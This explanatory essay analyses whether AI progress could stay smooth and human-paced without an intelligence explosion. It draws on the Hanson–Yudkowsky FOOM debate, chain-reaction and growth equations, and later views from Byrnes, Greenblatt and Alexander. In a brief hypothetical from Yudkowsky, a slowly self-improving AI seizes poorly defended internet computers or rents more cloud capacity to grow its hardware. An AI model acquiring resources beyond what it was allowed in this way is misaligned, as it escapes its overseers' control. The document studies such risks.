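# Why smooth, human-paced AI progress without an intelligence explosion is thought unlikely but not ruled out

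## What the scenario says and where it comes from

In an intelligence explosion, AI greatly speeds up AI progress, so that years of advances happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at designing AI than the one before.

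In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an intelligence explosion, described a scenario in which human researchers keep improving AI at the speed at which they think and experiment until it matches an ordinary person. No explosion follows, whether from the AI modifying itself or from its makers giving it more hardware. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely but could find nothing that ruled it out.

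### The debate and the list

The description comes from a debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Carl Shulman and James Miller added guest posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky is a researcher, later republished the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local intelligence explosion, in which one AI system pulls far ahead of everything else.

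Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that people might build it either by writing the program directly or by copying human brains into software. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky would put it above 10%, though Yudkowsky had not supplied that figure himself.

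In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions from the end of the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) allowed for a wide range of FOOM speeds. He expected a FOOM to be quick by human standards if it came at all, but held that one lasting two years would still support the argument. A processor core running at two gigahertz performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^17 in two years.

On 3 December 2008 Yudkowsky published the post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He had argued in two earlier posts that an AI able to improve itself would very likely either stall or improve very rapidly. In this one he set out three courses of development that his analysis allowed, and others that it did not.

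1. Programmers with little or no fundamental understanding of intelligence build a mind that is duller than they are but works much faster. Its improvements to itself begin to feed on one another. It climbs to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and then explodes. Yudkowsky called this the major nightmare scenario for an AI with harmful goals.
2. Programmers with partial understanding build a mind that does a number of tasks very well but cannot really handle changing itself. They push it along, perhaps fairly smoothly, as far as the capability of an average human. More hardware does not set off a FOOM either.
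3. Programmers with a strong understanding of intelligence deliberately build a mind that can modify itself with precision, so that they can prove each change correct, or at least not catastrophic. Yudkowsky saw no other way to get a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals remain good for people. The demand for proof would slow such a mind down and the understanding behind it would speed it up.

Yudkowsky used k, a symbol from nuclear physics, to mark the point in the first course where improvements start to build on one another. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron releases. The reaction dies away at 0.9994 and grows at 1.0006, although the physics is almost identical. By analogy, when an AI's k is above one, each improvement it makes to itself leads to more than one further improvement of the same value. The AI in the second course never reaches that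 point by improving itself.

### What has to hold

Yudkowsky gave the second course only four sentences, but they contain several conditions, and each can fail while the others hold.

The programmers in this scenario have partial insight, meaning that they have found methods that work but have no full theory of why. Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean an item of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Partial insight distinguishes the scenario from the carefully planned Friendly AI, but not from the nightmare case, whose programmers may also have it. The scenario differs from the nightmare case because its AI cannot take over its own development.

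That inability is the second condition. Self-modification means that an AI changes its own program or learned parameters to make itself more capable. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers ask an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories than the one its own memory uses. If the AI succeeds, it can adopt the new method and become better at solving the next problem of this kind. Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for cases like this, in which an AI reworks the algorithms it thinks with. Humans who invent farming or science also make later inventions easier, but they don't change their own brains.

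A little self-improvement probably doesn't take an AI out of the scenario. Yudkowsky later described the same AI as "mostly" non-self-modifying, and he had already given two examples of self-improvement that soon stops. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can optimise itself and become perhaps 50% faster, but it gains nothing from doing so again. EURISKO, an early AI program that worked by rules of thumb, revised some of the rules by which it revised rules. The new rules worked noticeably better and produced a few more changes, but then the improvements stopped.

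The AI in the scenario cannot do "AI theory", so it lacks the insight into its own workings, and into how intelligence works, that it would need to redesign itself. By Yudkowsky's standard, an AI that fully controlled its own improvement would have to be able to rewrite the standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, as well as its own source code.

Third, human researchers drive the progress throughout. Yudkowsky distinguished the thinking a mind does from the process that builds the mind. Natural selection built the human brain, and programmers build an AI unless and until it takes over the job. In the scenario it never does, so progress is human-paced, meaning that it is limited by how fast human researchers think and work. Yudkowsky did not use that term. Human-paced progress need not be steady, because knowledge helps people find more knowledge. Yudkowsky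 thought that human brains had produced exponential or slightly faster progress while hardly changing themselves.

Later usage has blurred this condition. In the 2008 posts, recursive self-improvement meant an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Ord uses the term for any loop in which AI helps to improve AI, including cases where an AI builds an entirely new system, where humans still do almost all of the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful for describing how companies develop AI, so from here on the term means a loop in which each improvement to AI makes AI better at producing the next one. This sense also includes a case missing from the 2008 wording, an AI that cannot alter itself but writes much of the code for its successor. Such an AI would meet the condition about self-modification but fail the one about who does the pushing.

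The last condition concerns compute, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as the processing power, hardware and computational capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. Yudkowsky needed this condition because he believed that more hardware alone could set off a FOOM. The day before, he had imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it had already identified would take another fifty years. The AI then took over poorly defended computers on the internet or rented a bigger cloud. Its algorithm stayed the same, but each improvement now ran on thousands of times more hardware and was more likely to lead to others.

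In the scenario, an AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion just by expanding onto more hardware, either because it already uses so much of the available hardware that no large reserve is left, or because it scales very poorly. Yudkowsky's test was a hundredfold increase in hardware. If that would set off a FOOM, the AI does not fit the scenario. The scenario is still possible with a hardware overhang, meaning much more available compute than the AI needs, provided that the AI cannot turn the extra compute into much more capability.

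### Where the permission ends

Right after the three permitted courses, Yudkowsky listed some developments that "shouldn't happen" according to his analysis. One begins exactly like the scenario but continues for longer. Readers often merge the two, so he appears either to have allowed smooth progress without limit or to have denied that it could reach human level at all.

| | Permitted, though unlikely | "Shouldn't happen" |
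|---|---|---|
| The AI | Cannot really handle self-modification | Mostly non-self-modifying |
| Who pushes it | Its researchers | Its programmers |
| How far it gets | Average-human capability | Roughly human, then a very smart human, then a mild transhuman |
| Insight into its own workings | None | Still none |
| Course | Something like smooth | Goes on rising smoothly, with no intelligence explosion |
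| If it happened | A hit against Yudkowsky "to some degree" | Contrary to his analysis |

"Transhuman" here means above the smartest humans across most mental work, and a "mild" transhuman is not far above them.

The bottom row records two kinds of error. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain loses some credit if it rains. Yudkowsky accepted in advance that he would lose some credit in the same way if the scenario happened, but he gave no probability, so nobody can say how much. It would be a more serious error if a mind surpassed the best humans, still did not understand how it worked, and kept improving through its programmers' work, because his account of how intelligence develops implies that this does not happen.

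Yudkowsky did not classify cases between the average human and the mild transhuman. An AI that rose smoothly and without insight to the level of a very smart human would have gone further than the course he allowed, but only partway along the one he ruled out. *What I Think, If Not Why* places the point at which an AI can strongly and sustainably improve itself at, or probably well before, a "minimally transhuman mind" able to write its own textbooks of AI theory. Yudkowsky described that mind as an upper bound. On this reading, the absence of an explosion becomes harder to reconcile with his view with each step above the average human, and he rules it out once AI is mildly transhuman.

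"Human level" is too loose a phrase for stating the scenario, because it covers both the average person, who could not do original AI research, and the few people who can. Yudkowsky allowed for an AI at the average person's level, but he ruled out the scenario because of what he expected from an AI that could do original AI research.

The same list included two other developments. In one, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops permanently. The other is Yudkowsky's summary of what Hanson expected, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy speeds up together, growing exponentially with a much shorter doubling time than today's. Yudkowsky warned that he might have got Hanson's view mostly or entirely wrong. The future he described differs from the scenario because its AIs help to drive the acceleration.

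### Smooth does not mean slow

Smooth progress has no sudden jumps, but it can still be fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that has no sudden jumps. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows no more than a year later.

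Simple equations also show that smooth growth can be fast. Let A be an AI's capability and dA/dt the rate at which it grows. If dA/dt = c, where c is constant, capability rises in a straight line. If dA/dt = cA, so that AI improves in proportion to its capability, growth is exponential, and the curve is equally smooth whether capability doubles every ten years or every week. If dA/dt = cA², the solution is A = A₀/(1 − cA₀t), where A₀ is the starting level. This curve is also smooth until the finite time t = 1/(cA₀), as it approaches infinity. Ord, who treats all three curves as members of one family, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow the third all the way, since some limit would intervene.

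Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the observer's timescale. In a sphere of plutonium just past the critical point, with a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. Fast enough instruments would record a continuous curve, but a person in the room would experience a jump. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that people cannot count on having time to react.

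"Takeoff" is the usual name for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and many writers have used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objects that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because each generation of AI already helps to build the next. A sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

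The scenario claims that AI progress is smooth, that it is human-paced, and that it does not lead to an intelligence explosion. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. In Davidson's model, progress is smooth but not human-paced, because AI does more and more of the research. Progress made at a human pace can also be very uneven. In Yudkowsky's account of the history of science, single fields leap forward after a large insight and then advance slowly for years.

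The 2008 scenario also differs from what most forecasters now call a slow takeoff, because it has no accelerating loop in which AI improves AI. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a "slow" view that does include this loop. On that view, the loop is held back until machines automate the physical side of the work, such as making chips, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years instead of months. The 2008 scenario is closer to another view, which Cotra attributes to many sceptics, that there will be no takeoff at all. However, those sceptics are mainly making a claim about how much AI will speed up research, while Yudkowsky was describing how far programmers could push a single mind.

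## The case that a sudden jump would break smooth progress

Yudkowsky expected AI to break with earlier trends because a self-improving AI contains a feedback loop that evolution and human science lack. He set out the reasoning in "Recursive Self-Improvement" and developed it the next day in "Hard Takeoff".

### A loop that stalls or explodes

Yudkowsky started from two past cases of improvement. Natural selection made brains more sophisticated over hundreds of millions of years, at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human knowledge then grew exponentially or slightly faster, while human brains hardly changed. In both cases the process producing the improvements stayed much the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms becomes better at making further improvements.

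He illustrated this with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, the interest compounds and the total grows exponentially. Reinvesting replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), so the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated.

The result depends heavily on how strong the feedback is. Let I be an AI's ability to improve AI, and suppose dI/dt = c·I^a. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent a sets how much each gain in ability speeds up the next. If I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, then after t years I = e^t when a = 1, and I = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1 − a)) for other values of a.

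| Exponent a | I after one year | I after two years | I after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | – |

The middle rows differ little after one year. After ten years, an exponent of 0.9 gives a thousandfold gain and an exponent of 1.1 gives an infinite one. A real system would reach physical limits first, but Yudkowsky thought those limits were probably very far above human brains.

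Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". The equation supports only part of this. With a = 0.5, ability keeps rising without exploding, and its growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to about 17% in year ten. The same pattern holds for every exponent in the wide range between zero and one. In Yudkowsky's examples of stalling, the optimising compiler and EURISKO, the program ran out of improvements it could find, which the equation doesn't model. He also doubted that solving such equations would describe a real self-improving AI.

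A chain reaction is a better model of whether AI progress stalls or explodes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses it to separate three outcomes according to k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces. If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If k is well above one, each improvement quickly leads to the next, and the result is an explosion.

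Suppose that each improvement leads to k others of the same value. Counting the first improvement, the total is then 1 + k + k² + … With k = 0.5 the process ends after a total of 2 improvements, and with k = 0.9 it ends after 10. With k = 1.1, the hundredth round alone brings more than 13,000. Over a hundred rounds, the output per round stays within a factor of three of its starting value only if k is between about 0.99 and 1.01. Yudkowsky called the range between stalling and exploding the "soft-takeoff keyhole", and this arithmetic shows why he thought it extremely narrow.

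The length of each round matters as much as k. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The neutron level doubled only every two minutes, compared with every tenth of a second in the plutonium example, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. An AI that improves by rewriting its code might complete a round in hours. But if a round takes six months, because each new version needs a long training run, progress doubles only about every three and a half years even at k = 1.1. Slow rounds therefore allow smooth, human-paced progress across a much wider range of k.

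### Why the difficulty should not match the ability

Self-improvement could still stay at a steady pace if the work became harder exactly as fast as the AI became better at it. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. On the chart, the trend continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Answering off the cuff, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable.

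Yudkowsky saw no reason why chips should get harder to improve at the same rate as AI gets better at improving them. Suppose engineers who think at a constant speed double computing speed every 18 months. If the engineers instead run on the computers they build, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not believe this would actually happen, and by 2013 he no longer expected Moore's Law to play much part. But he argued that if chips had been getting harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made much slower progress than they did. To prevent one, the difficulty would have to rise sharply just as AI took over the work.

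This argument is stronger than the equation because it starts from a measured trend. But the human effort behind that trend grew too. By Yudkowsky's own account, the chip maker Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips, although computing power grew faster than the spending. He also suspected that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment bought roughly the same amount of progress each year. He blamed social factors that dilute the average researcher's contribution, but also mentioned a less cynical explanation, that later discoveries are harder. If that explanation is right, a self-improving AI would also face rising difficulty, and its growth could stay smooth without any coincidence.

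Yudkowsky never completely ruled out smooth progress. In 2008 he was tempted to say that history ruled it out, but he allowed for "small conceivable loopholes", such as the possibility that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. In 2013 he accepted that some minds might make slow, steady and significant progress at improving themselves. He thought the range of such minds need not be wide, and that any mind in it would be moving towards an explosion.

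### Objections to the keyhole

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky conceded that no mathematics would predict the course of an explosion, because real progress is full of jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and recursion would amplify them. In the comments, Phil Goetz replied that someone in that position should admit they don't know what will happen. On this view, a forecaster who can't predict the course of progress has no basis for claiming that it would stay smooth only under a narrow range of conditions.

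Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis. In astronomy, a keyhole is a small region near a planet where gravity would bend an asteroid's path into a later collision. He wrote that predicting exactly where Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole. He also expected most self-improving AIs to improve far more slowly or far faster than a human pace, just as most places in the universe are far too cold or too hot for people.

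Yudkowsky was right that a forecaster can call an outcome unlikely without predicting the exact course. But to estimate the chance that an asteroid passes through a keyhole, astronomers need to know roughly how its possible paths are spread out as well as the keyhole's size, and Yudkowsky had no comparable spread for AI. His comparison with temperature treats human speeds as a small part of a huge range, but people build the AI, choose its hardware and run its experiments, so its speed is not a random draw from that range. Another comment in the discussion pointed out that people would do all the early work on an AI, perhaps for many years, and that afterwards it would still depend for a time on the human economy for parts. This dependence on people makes human speeds more likely than their share of the range suggests.

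Another comment criticized the equation Yudkowsky used, dy/dt = m·y, on the grounds that the constant m can take any value, so no special value marks a keyhole or separates slow growth from fast. This is correct for exponential growth. Ability doubles every eight months if m is 1 per year and every 23 years if m is 0.03, and both curves are equally smooth.

With stronger feedback, the constant affects only the timing of an explosion. In the row with a = 1.5, cutting c from 1 to 0.01 per year delays the explosion from year 2 to year 200, and ability has only quadrupled after a century. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds in the long run, but the forecast for the coming decades is very different. Without an estimate of the constant, we can't conclude from the keyhole argument that self-improvement would be too fast for people to follow within any particular period.

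### Why the scenario escapes the argument

Even a very small keyhole would not rule out the scenario of 2008, because the argument applies to an AI that improves itself. The AI in the scenario depends on people, whose abilities stay about the same, so the variable I no longer appears on the right-hand side of the equation. Progress then follows the normal course of human research, as it does with aircraft or medicines. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that programmers who push an immature AI along get no benefit from recursion, only the usual human process in which knowledge leads to more knowledge. He also thought steady progress far more likely when the improver is roughly constant than when it improves itself.

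In 2013 he considered it a real possibility that human computer scientists would have to make the improvements to AI for a long time. He suggested that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice, and that an AI might likewise contribute very little to its own design until it could do computer science about as well as people.

Such a period might look smooth and still end in an explosion. Suppose that human researchers add one unit of ability a year and that an AI with ability I adds (I/10)² units a year. If ability starts at zero, it follows the curve I = 10·tan(t/10). After five years it reaches 5.5, compared with 5 from human work alone. After ten years the figures are 15.6 and 10, and after fifteen they are 141 and 15. The curve becomes infinite before the end of the sixteenth year. An observer in year five would see almost straight-line progress and could easily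 miss the AI's own contribution. In Yudkowsky's scenario, that contribution stays close to zero at least until the AI reaches the level of an average human.

The case against the scenario therefore requires a reason why human-driven progress would not stay smooth. The AI might gain enough insight to take over its own design. A large amount of extra hardware might make a slow self-improver fast. Or the programmers, without the AI's help, might reach a threshold where a small change in a mind's design makes it far more capable.

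### The break at AI theory

Yudkowsky mainly expected insight to bring a sudden break once an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do. Before then, an AI might find better settings for its own program, but people would still decide what kind of program it should be. Afterwards, it could take over the whole process, and each improvement would make it better at designing the next.

He expected this ability to appear around the time an AI's architecture could handle what humans handle. He said he didn't trust his sense of the timing but had nothing better to go on. His estimate leaves room for the scenario to hold until AI reaches the level of the average person, who cannot do AI theory either, but not until it reaches the level of the best AI researchers.

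In 2013 Yudkowsky widened the range of possible starting points. His upper bound was an AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on computer science in greater depth and breadth than any earlier designers. He reasoned that if that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His lower bound was an improved version of existing compilers and search programs, and his median estimate was somewhere in between.

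The lower part of this range does not require an AI to understand intelligence. Natural selection produced humans without foresight or theory, by trying something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI could be much more efficient than natural selection and still much less intelligent than a computer scientist. Such an AI might make many mediocre improvements to itself and use each one immediately. Yudkowsky gave much less than a 50% chance that the next program to combine intelligence and search in a new way would set off an explosion, but a much higher chance that some such program would do so over the following decades.

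Natural selection also supports the scenario of smooth progress, because it raised minds to human level fairly smoothly and without any insight. Programmers have partial insight, so they are better placed than natural selection was, and they may be able to do the same without building an AI that understands itself.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky drew two separate arguments from human evolution. He argued that better minds did not become steadily harder to produce, and he suggested that a small change in a mind can have an enormous effect on what it achieves.

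The first argument, from human evolution, supports the keyhole claim. Yudkowsky pointed out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. In 2013 he added a calculation from genetics. In a population of N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. For a 3% advantage among 500,000 individuals, the chance is about 6% and the time is about 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny advantages, most of them would have disappeared by chance and brain evolution would have slowed drastically.

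This is reasonable evidence that the returns did not collapse on the way to human level, but weaker evidence of how large they were. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger as early humans competed more with their brains, so similar intervals of time may involve very different amounts of selection. Yudkowsky also accepted that if people strongly preferred clever mates, small gains in intelligence may have brought unusually large rewards, which an AI trying to improve its own design would not get.

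The second argument applies directly to this scenario because it doesn't depend on self-modification. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar overall anatomy, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. Yet humans can do things that no chimpanzee could understand, such as travel to the Moon. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone fits the last gear. Programmers who improved an AI steadily could cross such a threshold without expecting it, and progress would then stop being smooth even though humans were still making all the improvements.

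He called this only a light suggestion. The two lineages split long enough ago for many complex changes to build up, so the gap may be the sum of a long series of steps. Evolution also could not have added one final part that made all the earlier ones useful, since each earlier step had to be useful by itself. Some of the changes might also be irrelevant to AI development. If early humans became more curious and used the brains they already had in new ways, programmers could give an AI the same motivation much earlier, and no jump would follow.

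The main rival explanation is culture. Much of humans' advantage comes from knowledge that no single brain produced, because humans can pass on what they learn through language and there are far more of them. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that a species crosses only once, bigger or better minds should not bring a second gain of the same size. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have barely crossed it, since they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another or make a thousand linked copies of Einstein, as AIs might. He doubted that such a young species was already 99% of the way over every important threshold.

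That reply makes further thresholds plausible but does not show that one lies between today's AI and the average human, where it would break the scenario. The cultural explanation also weakens the comparison for AI that learns from human writing, because such AI has access to the accumulated knowledge from the start. One change in one lineage, with several possible causes, cannot show how often minds make such jumps.

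### Byrnes's version without self-improvement

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) centres its argument on a threshold. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, however much their developers refine them. He expects a different kind of AI to make the jump. In 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used in an older post about LLMs. He explained that LLMs may keep improving and still lack some essential abilities, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming able to run the world.

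Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet found. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a largely uniform learning system, with about 100 million repeating units, that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit into a small genome. Yet with this one design, unmodified, people invented farming, computers and rockets, which are unlike anything people did on the African savannah.

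Byrnes's estimates are extreme compared with the history of LLMs. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs, the same gap takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, Byrnes puts the gap at zero to two years, and he thinks a single training run might close it. He estimates, with little confidence, that the new kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

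Byrnes expects such a short gap because LLMs and brain-like AI learn differently. LLMs get most of their power by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but, in his view, keeps them close to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He argues that getting to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like AI from reaching superintelligence would already have kept it from being useful.

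Byrnes therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky about the cause of the jump. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system further. Yudkowsky expected effort to rise sharply once AI could do AI research. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low from the start, so an ordinary team of people could make the jump. In his view, self-improvement would only shorten the last stage. By the time an AI was good enough at research to transform itself, it would already be good enough at everything else to be dangerous.

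If Byrnes is right, LLMs could improve smoothly for years through human work, as in the 2008 scenario, and no one could foresee the jump from their record. People would still be doing the work when progress jumped. The keyhole argument would not matter, because the jump would not involve a feedback loop.

### Replies to Byrnes

In the discussion below Byrnes's post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a weaker version of any new design would come first. Developers would combine it with LLMs and run it on huge amounts of compute long before they made it efficient. He expected someone to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also disputed the comparison with board games, because programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. LLMs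 have a simple core too. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain much of it, yet turning it into today's systems took years of research.

Greenblatt, a critic of Byrnes, gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end AI chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. That is a stricter claim than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gave higher odds to a looser kind of jump, a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress: about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before AI far exceeds human ability.

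Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes, using evolution to argue that the jump would be spread over years of research. Evolution finds new designs through small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so the brain's learning method should consist of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty. AI developers who found only some of them would get a weaker or more expensive AI. Byrnes answered that an AI with only some of the parts would do nothing that LLMs could not already do, so nobody would notice it until the work was almost complete. A further comment compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

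The steam engine example shows that something that evolved gradually may still be imitated suddenly, but it does not show that AI developers will happen to add the most important part last. Byrnes's answer also depends on the parts being of little use to LLMs. He argues that developers already know and use the brain's other learning methods, and that adding imitation to a brain-like AI would hold it back. A person who automatically repeated what others said would learn less than one who stopped to ask what they meant. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from imitation, and that developers would find some way to use human data if it gave them results earlier. Developers have strong commercial reasons to try such combinations, which makes it less likely that brain-like AI will be developed completely separately from LLMs.

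Some readers doubted that the cortex uses an unknown method. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The reader also noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for LLMs, have matched its performance without clearly beating it. This suggests that scale matters more than design, at least among the designs developers have tried, but Byrnes's argument depends on a design they haven't tried. In July 2026, Byrnes added that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs comes from their dependence on data and compute, and so is a poor guide to brain-like AI.

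Byrnes's view of LLMs is easier to test. He expects them to remain research aids, like a programming library or a search engine. That prediction would fail if LLMs found the new design largely by themselves, but he doubts this would matter much to his argument, which concerns what happens after the design is found.

Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), argues that even a completely new design would probably continue the existing trend. In the past, new designs let developers keep getting better results from more compute after older methods no longer could. As long as LLMs improve with scale, the leading companies have little reason to risk switching to a replacement. If LLMs stall, the companies will try alternatives researchers have already proposed, and Alexander expects progress to resume from where LLMs stopped at about the same rate.

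This fits a new design that needs as much compute as LLMs do. But Alexander also notes that most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the companies have now done. A company that adopted a new design in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. If the design were as efficient as Byrnes expects, that would be thousands of times more compute than it needed, and nothing would limit it to the level where LLMs had stopped.

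## The case that progress stays gradual

Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect one machine or one discovery to make most of the difference. Hanson argued in the 2008 debate that economic history gives little support for this, because progress comes from many small innovations that spread between groups. Other sceptics argue that improvements to AI get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The two arguments are independent. Progress worldwide could still speed up enormously if innovations spread as Hanson describes, and one company could stay ahead of the rest even if improvements get harder to find.

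### Hanson's economy of small innovations

In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were investors considering a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself and repeat the process until its costs are low enough to dominate most of the world's industries. Such loops are common. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example. But Hanson observed that these loops usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what evidence could persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

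Hanson then offered a real candidate, the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that his team build computer tools, use them to work better, and so build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and shared editing on screen, years before the rest of the industry had them. But the team's lead didn't keep growing, and the rest of the industry took up its ideas and developed them further.

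Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive", because better tools didn't change the brains of the people using them. Simple arithmetic supports him, because if programmers spend 5% of their time searching through code, even a perfect search tool saves them only that 5%. But the same limit applies to an AI that automates only part of AI research, so his reply is strongest for an AI that can already do nearly all of it.

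Hanson applied his view of the economy to minds too. He thought an AI's ability would depend mainly on how much it knew, and he drew that lesson from EURISKO, the program that revised its own rules and then stalled. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, later started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's talent, but Hanson defended it. He argued that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers kept discarding the knowledge they had by starting again with new designs. If he was right, a small team with a clever design could not get far on its own, because it would need more knowledge than it could build up.

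He also expected AI developers to share. New technologies tend to appear in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards, because a product that works with everyone else's parts has an advantage. A secretive AI project would have to match the combined progress of rivals who traded with one another.

Hanson still expects economic growth to become much faster. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years since industry took over. A third jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In "AI Risk, Again", a 2023 blog post, he still expected such a change sometime in the next few centuries, with AI as its most likely cause. He thought the transition might take about a decade and leave an economy that doubled every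 few months or faster.

An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Hanson therefore rejects FOOM but allows an intelligence explosion in the broader sense, as long as the whole economy goes through it together. Human researchers would set the pace only until that transition. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could use the resources elsewhere in the meantime.

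### Yudkowsky's replies to Hanson

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade their improvements. In 2008 each research group had its own design, and nobody could move a skill from one program to another. If AIs couldn't trade improvements, one that found a better way to think would keep the benefit to itself, and its lead would grow. Hanson replied that such variety in designs was typical of an early stage of research and would shrink once AI became a commercial product.

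Language models partly match what each of them expected. Developers generally can't move learned parameters between models of different designs, but they can read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train a model on text written by a rival's model. Improvements therefore spread after a delay, which matters more when progress is faster. A six-month lag is minor if capability doubles every two years, but very large if it doubles every month.

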